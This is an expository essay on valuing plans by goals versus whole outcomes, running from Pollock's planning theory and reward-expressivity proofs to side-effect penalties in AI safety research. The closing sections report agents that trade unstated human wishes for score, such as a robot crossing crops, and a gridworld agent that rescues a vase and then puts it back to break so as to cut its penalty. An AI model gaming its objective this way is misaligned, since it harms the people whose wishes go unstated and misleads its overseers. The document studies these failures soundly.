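The office robot can also get started. It begins with no plans, considers the delivery to office 1, and adopts it because 40 is more than 0. Adding a recharge would still make the plan better, but this is now a further improvement the robot can make and no longer counts against the delivery.

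### When a better change is already known

Taken literally, the rule is too permissive. Suppose the robot has thought of both deliveries. Going to office 2 would raise the value of its master plan from 0 to 35, so the rule allows it, although the robot knows that going to office 1 would raise the value to 40. The rule also can't require the robot to make every change that passes the test, because both deliveries pass and making both would be a mistake.

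Pollock says elsewhere in the paper that the better of two local plans is the one that adds more to the master plan. The rule needs this addition, so that the agent makes a change that leads to the highest expected utility among those it has found. This is again a kind of optimising, but over a short list of changes to the same master plan.

Differences in scope can still mislead an agent that follows the amended rule. If the robot has thought only of "office 1" and "office 2, then recharge", it will choose the second, which is worth 60. If it keeps looking, it can correct the mistake by replacing office 2 with office 1, which raises the value to 65. But the mistake becomes permanent if the robot sets off for office 2 before finding the better plan. An agent can reduce this risk by dividing a proposal into parts that don't affect each other and checking whether each part has a better alternative.

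Pollock contrasts his view with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that an agent should set a threshold and accept any plan that reaches it. With a threshold of 50, a satisficing robot would turn down the delivery worth 40 even if it had thought of nothing else. It would accept the plan worth 60 and keep it even after discovering the one worth 65. Pollock's robot accepts the 40 provisionally and moves on to the 60 and the 65 as it finds them. It never finishes planning, so when it is time to act, it has to use the best plan it has found. Pollock's rule doesn't specify how long the robot should keep looking, although, as Bratman and colleagues stressed, deliberation also uses limited resources.

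### When several changes have to come together

An agent that tries one small change at a time can get stuck. Suppose it plans to make the overloaded trip, worth 140. Swapping that trip for the gold trip lowers the value to 90, and swapping it for the silver trip lowers the value to 70. An agent that insisted on an improvement at every step would never reach the plan of making both the gold and silver trips, which is worth 160.

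A shopper has the same problem if they refuse to pay 20 for a left shoe, then refuse to pay 20 for the right one, and so miss a pair worth 100.

The rule allows these joint changes, since a change can contain any number of additions and deletions, but they are hard to find. With 30 possible additions and deletions, there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs, but more than a billion combinations altogether. Checking them all would require the kind of search that ruled out universal plans.

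Pollock suggests letting work on one plan lead the agent to the others it has to change. The agent makes a rough plan, looks for flaws in it, including clashes with the master plan, and then repairs either the new plan or the old ones. An agent making the gold trip would notice that the overloaded trip carries the same gold and delete it. It would then notice that nothing in its plans delivers the silver, and add a second trip. This works if the agent compares the master plan before and after the whole series of repairs. If it applied the rule after each repair, it would stop at 90 and go back.

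No such clash would lead the agent to consider buying the shoes. The agent has to take steps that a test for improvements doesn't include: wanting a wearable pair, working out that this takes a left shoe and a right shoe, and evaluating the two purchases together.

### What goals are still good for

For Pollock, the purpose of planning is to find plans with positive expected utility, and goals are only a means of finding them. An agent that constructed plans at random and evaluated each one would hardly ever come across a good one. It is much more likely to find one if it starts from something valuable and works backwards to what would bring it about, and then to what would bring that about.

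With goals in Wellman and Doyle's sense, an agent can also avoid some comparisons, because it can discard a plan if an otherwise identical one achieves the same goals and at least one other.

An agent can use its goals to construct modest plans one at a time and add each to its master plan, assuming that each is independent of the rest until it finds interference. This approach also assumes that rough plans for achieving goals usually have positive expected utility and that small changes can often repair the interference. Pollock presents this part of his theory as speculative and offers no program that implements it.

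Pollock also thinks working from current goals isn't always enough. Someone walking through tiger country carries a gun before there is a tiger to escape from. Pollock suggests treating escape as a hypothetical goal and multiplying its value by the chance that it will become a real one. If escaping is worth 1,000 and the chance of meeting a tiger is 0.02, the hypothetical goal is worth 20. A gun that raises the chance of escape by 0.7 is then worth 14, so the walker should take it if the burden of carrying it is less than 14. Pollock notes that Boutilier and colleagues make a similar observation but treat it as a criticism of planning from goals.

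Some of the things an agent cares about aren't goals of this kind. A robot truck should avoid running out of fuel, but if its goal were never to run out, a single failure would make the goal permanently unachievable, and the truck would have no further reason to keep its tank filled. Pollock treats the general wish to avoid running out as a disposition to form a new goal, such as refuelling before noon, whenever the tank gets low.

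### Solving the goals separately, then merging

A planning method from the same period shows how separate values can guide a search without determining its result. Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1997), in *Prioritized Goal Decomposition of Markov Decision Processes*, divide a problem by its goals, solve each subproblem alone, and merge the solutions. In their example, a workshop earns 10 if a first part is both pressed and drilled, 7 if that part is painted, and 2 if a second part, which has already been pressed, is drilled. Drilling a pressed part usually makes the drill bit too hot to use again, and both pressing and drilling spoil any paint.

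With six yes-or-no facts, the whole problem has 64 states. Planning for the first part alone involves only 16, and planning for the second only 8. One good plan for the first part is to press, drill and paint it, but drilling it after pressing would probably leave the bit too hot for the second part.

To merge the solutions, the program searches for a sequence of actions while tracking, for each part, the most the workshop could still get from it if it ignored the other. Taking the other part into account can only lower this figure, so the sum of the two figures is an optimistic estimate of the total. If the sequence starts with pressing the first part, neither figure falls, but drilling either part next lowers the figure for the other. Drilling the first part before pressing it keeps the bit cool, so the workshop can drill the second part next, then press and paint the first. If drilling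 always heated the bit, the program would choose to drill the more valuable first part and make the other hole by hand, which works 70 per cent of the time.

A quicker version fixes the steps essential to the most important goals and fits the rest of the plan around them. It searches less, but may give up a lesser goal that the agent could have achieved by pursuing the main one differently. Rewards that depend on each other, such as those for pressing and drilling the first part, have to go into the same group. Otherwise, the separate figures would be wrong before the merging began.

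### How people draw up a shortlist

People seem to divide the work in a similar way. They usually think of a few options and evaluate only those. To test what makes an option come to mind, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, taught participants that some of 14 common nouns were worth many points and others few. They then gave the participants eight new tasks, such as naming the word with the most vertical lines in its letters. The participants knew that the old points were irrelevant to these tasks.

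Of 300 participants, 205 met the conditions for the analysis. They picked words that suited the new tasks, but also picked formerly valuable words more often than chance would explain. In the model that best fitted their choices, participants drew up a shortlist of two to four words, partly by past value, and then chose from it by current value. Past value had an average weight of 17 per cent in the shortlisting, though it had little influence on about half of the participants. The model included only words each person could later recall, so participants hadn't simply forgotten the words with few points.

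In nine experiments reported in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) asked people directly which options had come to mind. In one experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing, and they had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food they had considered, including those they had quickly rejected, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the situation.

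| | Above the midpoint | Below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| General liking, all foods considered | 66% | 13% |
| Suitability, all foods considered | 49% | 33% |
| Suitability, foods chosen | 85% | 3% |

The 185 people in the analysis mostly thought of foods they liked. Many of those foods were unsuitable, but people hardly ever chose an unsuitable one. In a follow-up, how much people generally liked a food was a better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they ate it.

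People already had tastes in food before the study, so Morris and colleagues also ran experiments with newly taught values. Participants learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, a task unrelated to the points. Months with more points were still more likely to come to mind. The effect was small, with the odds roughly 40 per cent higher for the highest-scoring month than for the lowest in the first of these experiments. After a month came to mind, its points had no detectable influence on whether people chose it.

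It is hard to stop general value from influencing which options come to mind. People asked which dinner they would least want were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than people asked for their favourite were to think of one they disliked. Part of that gap could arise if people know more dishes they like. A version with months avoids this problem and found a difference in the same direction, but the result was significant in only one of its two data sets. There was also no clear effect when every month lost points instead of gaining them. All the experiments that asked what had come to mind relied on people's memory of their own thoughts.

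The researchers' simulations suggest why a shortlist of this kind is useful. An agent has 1,000 options and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an option in its current context takes 1 unit, and acting takes 25. If the agent evaluates every option, it can act only once. If it always takes the option that has been best on average, it can act 41 times, but it often chooses badly. With a shortlist of five, it can act 34 times and evaluate all five options before each action. When past value was an imperfect guide to current value, the best shortlists had between 2 and 12 options. Evaluating every option was reasonable only when there were few options and acting took a long time.

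These experiments are about meals and words rather than plans, and they describe how people choose without showing that they choose well. But the values people used for shortlisting resemble the values of goals in isolation, since they come from past experience and ignore the current situation. Such values take little computation, so an agent can apply them to a thousand options. A mistake does limited harm if the agent evaluates the shortlisted options in context before choosing, although that step can't recover a good option that was left off the list.

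## Could everything that matters be written into the goals?

Somebody choosing dinner after dental surgery wants food that they like and that needs little chewing. If both wants count as goals, mashed potato and steak differ in which goals they meet. A defender of goal-level valuation can make the same point about the courier, who wanted the parcel to arrive but also wanted the crops to survive and the trip to use little money and fuel. On this view, the courier's mistake was leaving goals off the list, and a full list would determine the value of every plan.

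The objection works well for the original courier. Suppose the courier starts the day with resources worth 120. "At least 1 is left" can be a goal, and so can "at least 2 are left", and so on up to 120, each worth 1. The survival of the crops is a goal worth 60. Goal-level valuation then gives these figures, with no separate term for costs or side effects:

| Plan | Parcel arrives | Crops survive | Resources left | Total | Total compared with doing nothing |
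|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ring road | 95 | 60 | 100 | 255 | 75 |
| Take a shortcut across a planted field | 99 | 0 | 110 | 209 | 29 |
| Hire a helicopter | 100 | 60 | 0 | 160 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 0 |

The last column matches the expected utilities exactly, and the courier could have set all these values before looking at any route. The defender also doesn't have to claim that anyone could write out such a list for a real agent. As long as a list exists, a plan's value depends only on the values of goals.

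### Turning optional goals into required ones

A list of weighted wishes can still count as a list of goals. A classical planner's goals are things the plan has to achieve, but Keyder and Geffner showed how to convert optional goals into required ones.

In the converted problem, a plan starts with ordinary actions and then uses a special action called "end", after which no ordinary action is available. The planner can collect the goals it has achieved, or take a penalty for forgoing the ones it has missed, only after "end". Collecting a goal and forgoing it both use up a condition that both require, so a finished plan contains exactly one of the two for each goal. Without the "end" action, the planner could collect the reward for intact crops in the morning and drive over them in the afternoon.

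Take the courier's two goals, the parcel (100) and the crops (60), and suppose that every route is certain to deliver.

| Plan | Cost of ordinary actions | Cost of forgone goals | Total cost | Net benefit in the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ring road | 20 | 0 | 20 | 140 |
| Take the shortcut | 10 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Hire a helicopter | 120 | 0 | 120 | 40 |

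The last two columns always add up to 160, the value of both goals together. Keyder and Geffner prove this in general. If π is a plan, π′ is its converted version, c is cost and u(p) is the value of goal p, then

c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over the goals that π misses
= Σ u(p) over all goals − [Σ u(p) over the goals that π achieves − c(π)]

The part in square brackets is the plan's net benefit, and the first sum is the same for every plan.

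They also imposed a fixed order on the collecting and forgoing steps, which leaves one converted version of each plan. Otherwise, with ten optional goals, a planner could arrange those steps in 3,628,800 ways without changing the plan in any way that matters.

On the competition problems, the conversion helped some programs much more than others. The HSP\* family rose from 49 solved problems to 78. Its version for optional goals had worked out the best plan for roughly every subset of the goals, and it also used a different search method. Mips-XXL fell from 55 to 50. The competition's winner, Gamer, could run on the converted problems in only three of the six domains, where it rose from 42 to 47.

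The difference was larger among programs that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best one. LAMA, an ordinary cost-based planner, found the best plan of any program tested on 97 of 110 converted problems (the text of the paper gives 98). The most successful specialised planner did so on 34. Benton and colleagues had earlier found the opposite with an older form of the conversion. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result to the planner's cost estimate, which led it to give up every optional goal.

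All these tests start from values somebody has already assigned, so they measure how easily a program finds the best plan, not whether the values are right. The converted problem also adds up the values of goals just as the original did. The penalty for forgoing a goal is the same whatever else the plan achieves, so if the original problem gives a pair of shoes too low a value, the converted problem will too.

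### When the list needs combinations

A longer list of goals therefore helps only if its items are additively independent. The courier's items were, but suppose again that the field belongs to the recipient, who is much less pleased to get a parcel from somebody who has just flattened the crops. Leaving driving costs aside, the utilities are:

| | Crops survive | Crops flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel arrives | 160 | 40 |
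| Parcel doesn't arrive | 60 | 0 |

The parcel adds 100 in the first column and 40 in the second, so no pair of separate values fits all four totals. The defender can add a third item, "the parcel arrives and the crops survive". If the parcel is worth 40, the crops 60 and the combination another 60, all four totals are correct.

Keyder and Geffner allow for items like this. They add a fact that the planner can make true at no cost if the combination holds at the end of the plan, and treat this fact as an ordinary optional goal. They handle penalties by rewarding the opposite condition. So the courier could instead list the parcel at 100, the crops at 60, and a penalty of 60 if the parcel arrives and the crops are flattened. The conversion replaces this penalty with a reward of 60 for every outcome in which the parcel doesn't arrive or the crops survive. This raises all four totals by 60,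 so the ranking doesn't change.

Both lists rank every plan correctly, but the parcel is worth 40 on the first and 100 on the second. The 40 is what its arrival adds if the crops are ruined, and the 100 is what it adds if they survive. The courier has to know how the parcel and the crops interact before assigning either number. An agent that took the 100 from the second list and ignored the penalty would again be valuing the parcel in isolation.

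As with the two taxis, a list of goals can reproduce any utilities if it includes enough combinations of goals as items. In the extreme case, each item is a complete outcome, including how the plan brought it about, and exactly one item is true at the end. Valuing the plan by its goals then gives the same sum as calculating its expected utility.

The defender of the reduction is right that some list of "goals" always gives the correct value, but the agent has to judge whole outcomes to write that list. The word "goals" also fits these items poorly. An agent can compare having a parcel with not having one while holding everything else equal, but if the item already includes everything else, nothing is left to hold equal.

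### How finely should outcomes be divided?

If the defender can make the items as detailed as they like, it is unclear what would count as too much detail. John Broome raised this problem for decision theory in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou sets out Broome's argument and replies to it in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018).

In Broome's example, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he picks mountaineering. His preferences seem to be circular, which breaks transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

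Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If these are two different outcomes, his ranking from best to worst is

home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering

and the circle has gone.

Sometimes what matters can clearly be written into the goals. Amartya Sen describes a guest who would choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when the host offers both apples and will eat whichever one is left, the guest politely takes the small one. The guest cares about manners as well as fruit, so taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking the big apple instead of an orange.

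Broome worries that anyone with circular preferences can remove the circle by redescribing the options. A courier who prefers the ring road to the shortcut, the shortcut to the helicopter, and the helicopter to the ring road can claim to value "a helicopter when the ring road was open" as a separate outcome. Transitivity then rules out nothing. A list of goals that can be adjusted to fit any choice can't help the courier choose, because some version of the list would support whatever the courier does.

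Maurice's actual choices can't show whether his explanation is honest either. He will never have to choose between staying at home when the alternative is Rome and staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, because those options arise in different situations.

Broome suggests two ways to stop this. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes unless their difference justifies a preference. If avoiding looking like a coward is a poor reason to climb a mountain, the first rule treats Maurice's two ways of staying at home as one outcome and the second requires him to be indifferent between them, so his preferences are irrational under either rule.

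Both rules require judging what is worth caring about. Broome thinks this is a serious problem for moderate Humeans, who hold that rational preferences must be consistent with one another but that no preference is irrational by itself. He concludes that they must either accept some limits on what people may prefer or admit that consistency doesn't constrain practical choices.

James Dreier tried to avoid this dilemma by asking Maurice to imagine a choice between going mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative was Rome. If Maurice would prefer to stay at home, his circular choices reflect something he cares about rather than a mistake. Mamou doubts that this test is reliable. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she is sensitive to an old rivalry between Italy and her home country, and feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Her choices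 seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test.

Mamou's own reply is that decision theory starts from a description of the problem and assumes that the description includes everything relevant. Maurice has to choose which description he claims is complete. If he chooses the one with three outcomes, he is irrational, but if he chooses the one with four, he isn't. Deciding which description is right requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou recommends but doesn't supply.

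This is a good defence of decision theory, but it doesn't help somebody who hopes to get a plan's value from a complete list of goals. On both Mamou's and Broome's accounts, somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes matter before the calculation starts, and ending the list with "and everything else that matters" leaves that decision unmade.

### Rewards for single steps

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has its own version of the complete list. The items are the steps of an activity, and each step earns a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of these rewards.

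If the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened before it, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that an agent with a utility for whole histories can simply define the reward for a step as the change in utility that it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

where h is the history so far and t is the new step. Somebody who buys a left shoe and then a right one gets 5 for the first and 95 for the second, and the total is 100, as it should be. But a right shoe earns 5 when it comes first and 95 when it comes second, so its reward isn't fixed in isolation. An agent may also be unable to compute such rewards, since it would have to remember everything that had happened.

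Researchers therefore mostly study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Her task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They prove that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can capture.

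One of their tasks is to cross a grid while always moving in the same direction, whichever that is. The state records only the agent's position, so the reward for going north from a square can't depend on whether the agent went north before. Their smallest example of this problem has two states and two actions, and the agent has to use each action in exactly one of the states.

A gardening robot could have a task like this. Suppose it plants one flower bed and then another, each with tulips or roses, and its owner wants one bed of each. The state records only which bed the robot is at. Let T₁ and R₁ be the rewards for tulips and roses in the first bed, and T₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second, with any discount for delay already included. Then

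(T₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + T₂) = (T₁ + T₂) + (R₁ + R₂)

The left side adds the two results the owner wants, and the right side adds the two the owner doesn't want. The sums are equal whatever the rewards are, so the wanted results can't both score higher than both others. If the wanted results tie for the best score, all four results tie. The owner's preferences fail the same test as the pair of shoes, except that here the parts come one after the other.

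The task becomes expressible with a small change, if the owner would accept anything except two beds of roses. A reward of 1 for each bed of tulips then gives the acceptable results scores of 2, 1 and 1, and gives two beds of roses 0. Every acceptable result scores higher than the unacceptable one, although no Markov reward can give the three acceptable results exactly equal scores and still score two beds of roses lower.

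Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of these sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people want done, so the exact shares matter less than the finding that failures also occur outside specially constructed cases. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

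Another of their theorems concerns a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will work in. A task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. In that case, Alice can't fix the rewards once and reuse them everywhere, even if her task never changes.

### The conditions for a sum of rewards

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what preferences have to be like for Markov rewards to express them. They start from preferences over probability distributions of histories and require five conditions. The first four are the usual ones behind expected utility:

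- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of some third thing doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition is new. It says that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed number γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are rewards r(t) for single steps such that

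u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

and the utilities rank every distribution correctly.

The preferences of the gardening robot's owner violate the fifth condition. The owner prefers roses in the second bed if the first has tulips, but tulips if the first has roses. Multiplying the difference in value between the two flowers by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it.

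Enlarging the state removes this counterexample. If the state at the second bed also includes what is growing in the first, the designer can give a reward of 1 for planting the other kind of flower and 0 for planting the same kind. According to Bowling and colleagues, later work by Abel and others showed that a simple procedure for constructing states handles the problem this way.

The idea is much older than the counterexample. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wanted to reward an office robot for bringing coffee only if somebody had recently asked for it. In their method, the designer describes the rewarded behaviour with a formula about the past. A program works out what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now, adds that to the state, and repeats the process for earlier steps, so that the larger state keeps only the history that affects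 rewards. Standard methods can then find the best policy.

The designer still has to decide what the goal means over time. Bacchus and colleagues list several readings of "achieve G". A robot could get a reward at every step at which G holds, only the first time it holds, at every step after it has first held, or at most once every so many steps. A robot meant to tidy a laboratory would have a reason to keep it tidy under the first scheme, but no reason to tidy it again under the second.

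Enlarging the state also gives the agent more cases to distinguish. To tell whether somebody asked for coffee in the last ten steps, the robot has to track how long ago the latest request was, which can turn 100 states into 1,100. If the reward could depend on every detail of the past, an agent with four possible actions would have to distinguish about a trillion sequences of actions after 20 steps.

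In the enlarged problem, planting roses in the second bed is worth 1 after tulips and 0 after roses. The designer has made the sum work by splitting one action into two, just as combining the parcel and the crops into a joint item made the courier's list work. The counterexample does not refute the reward hypothesis, but the reward for planting roses now depends on the rest of the plan.

### Purposes that no state can rescue

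Enlarging the state helps only with the fifth condition. If preferences violate any of the first four, no utility function exists even for complete histories, so adding history to the state can't produce one.

Bowling and colleagues show that this happens with some goals that include a limit. Suppose a courier wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average crop damage to 10 or less. A careful route earns 50 and does no damage. A fast one earns 60 but does damage of 20, which is over the limit, so the courier prefers the careful route. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the courier works or has the day off. The careful route then earns 25 on average. The fast one earns 30 and does average damage of 10, which is within the limit, so the courier prefers it. Adding the same chance of a day off to both routes reverses the preference, which violates independence.

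A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that limiting average damage is a bad way to care about crops, and that the courier should instead count a penalty for each unit of damage. That may well be good advice, but a courier who has promised a farmer to keep average damage below a limit can't replace the limit with a penalty, because the two express different purposes.

Another option is to keep several totals instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that choose one definite action in each state, can be characterised by some set of several Markov rewards. The gardening robot's owner could count beds of tulips with one reward and beds of roses with another, and ask for at least one of each. This doesn't require a larger state, but it gives up having a single number to rank every plan.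 Bowling and colleagues note that the extra expressive power always requires breaking at least one of their conditions.

Completeness is also open to dispute, because people sometimes find two things, perhaps justice and mercy, incomparable without being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that if the reward hypothesis is true, rewards can encode only purposes that leave no room for incomparable or incommensurable values. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, likewise treats the truth of the hypothesis as depending on what "goals and purposes" means. If a judge can't rank a just sentence against a merciful one, adding "justice" and "mercy" to a list of goals won't help, because the judge would still have to assign a number to each.

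## What happens when an artificial agent is given only a goal?

Nobody can judge every outcome in advance, so people who build or use an artificial agent usually give it a short goal and leave the rest of what they want unsaid. A human courier told to "get this parcel to the farm" infers much of the rest. A program that searches for the plan with the highest score takes those unstated wishes into account only if they affect the score. If the user cares about x and y but the score depends only on x, the program will give up any amount of y for the smallest gain in x.

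Suppose a delivery robot's score counts the parcel's arrival and the driving costs but not damage to crops. While the robot knows only the ring road, its best score is 75, which is also the plan's expected utility for the courier. With a better route finder, the robot discovers the shortcut across the field. Its score rises to 89, but the courier's expected utility falls to 29. Finding more plans can never lower the robot's best score, but it can make the courier worse off. An incomplete goal is more dangerous in a capable agent because a less capable one may never find the destructive plan.

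### A wish with one condition

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets the outcome its user has specified. The user is in a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. He shows the device her photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

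The user would also have to say that he wants her neither burned nor traumatised, that he would accept the death of the family dog but would rather avoid it, and so on. Each correction adds another of his judgements, until the wish lists every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality".

This claim is not true of every device, because the danger depends on how strongly the device favours some outcomes over others. The pump accepts each course of events with some probability and otherwise resets time. An outcome's final chance is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by the probability that the pump accepts it. Suppose rescuers would ordinarily reach the mother three times in ten, and the chance of an explosion is one in a million. A mild setting accepts any outcome in which she is outside and 1 per cent of those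 in which she is still inside. An extreme setting strongly favours outcomes that move her farther away. It always accepts the explosion, but accepts an ordinary rescue only once in a billion times and her staying inside once in a trillion.

| Outcome | Ordinary chance | Mild setting | Extreme setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 70% | 2.3% | under 0.001% |
| Rescuers bring her out | 30% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
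| An explosion throws her out | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 99.97% |

The mild setting makes a rescue very likely, even though its wish doesn't mention her survival. This works only because rescue was already far more likely than an explosion. If rescue had been less likely than an explosion, any setting strong enough to get her out would probably have killed her, unless it distinguished between the two.

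### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. If going through the vase is quicker, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

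Amodei and colleagues suggest tackling side effects in general, because they are often similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Side effects are also likely to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A designer might therefore penalise an agent for changing its environment, without specifying which changes matter. The designer would then not need a complete list of goals, but would still have to define "change".

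### Penalising lost possibilities

In an early attempt to do this, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the world has moved from that baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a ban, a penalty can allow a robot to break eggs for an omelette, because the reward is large and there is no other way to make one. It can still stop the robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

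Their measure of d, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, R also falls as the number of steps needed increases.

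*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small problems on grids, includes one in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can push it back. A penalty for losing access to the starting state can't distinguish the two paths. Even after pushing the box back, the agent is on the other side of it, so neither path allows a return to the exact starting state.

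Relative reachability distinguishes pushing the box right from pushing it into the corner. Suppose the agent could reach 100 states from the baseline, but only 90 after pushing the box right and 40 after pushing it into the corner. Ignoring the number of steps needed, the values of d are 0.1 and 0.6. With β at 10, the penalty is 5 larger for the corner, enough to justify a few extra steps, each of which lowers the reward by 1. In the experiment, the unsafe path scored 0 and the safe path scored 1. Agents with no penalty or the simpler penalty scored 0, and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

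This is weak evidence that the method would work outside a grid. The exact measure compares every pair of states, which isn't practical in larger environments. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength, β, separately for each penalty and environment, keeping whichever of eight values did best by the designer's true preferences. The results show that some strength works, but a designer who didn't already know which side effects were bad couldn't find it this way.

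### Changes the agent did not cause

Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalised for any distance from its starting state, the obvious baseline, would also resist natural changes and other people's actions.

Krakovna and colleagues built an environment that shows this. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who will eat it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its own goal equally quickly with or without touching the dish. With no penalty, it scored 0.8, where 1 means never interfering. With a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state, it scored 0, because it took the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi makes every state that contains it unreachable, and the agent is penalized for that loss even though it didn't cause it.

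Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent lets the person eat the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. But the baseline fails in another environment, where a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns 50 for removing it. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With a discounted relative reachability penalty and this baseline, it scored 0, because it took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break.

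The agent put the vase back after saving it because the vase is broken in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a departure from that baseline. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 5, the test lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses 1 point for each later step with the vase intact. If it leaves the vase safe, it loses 15 points. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 8, it loses only 3, and it keeps the 50-point reward either way. Because the penalty applies to the intended result as well as to side effects, the agent scores higher by undoing the rescue.

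A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing at just its latest step. The agent is then penalized once for removing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to the customer | Vase about to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi away | Agent saves the vase |
| Agent never acts | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
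| Agent skips its latest step | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase |

The stepwise comparison has to include the future as well as the present. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the future that would follow the agent's action with the one that would follow inaction, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing from then on.

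Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of harmlessness. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing at any moment. An agent that spills coffee in the car is therefore not penalized, since the crash would have spilled it too. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but a designer has to understand driving to choose it. Like the rule for holding everything else equal when judging a goal, the baseline has to come from someone who knows what matters in the situation.

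### Protecting goals that nobody has stated

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what the agent could still achieve. Their early method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions besides its main reward R. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. The agent's modified reward is

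R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so the baseline is stepwise inaction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Say there are two auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing now. Pushing a crate into a corner reduces them to 4 and 9, a total change of 7. With λ at 0.67, their default, the penalty is 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23. Pushing the crate somewhere recoverable might reduce them only to 9.5 and 9.8, for a penalty of about 0.02.

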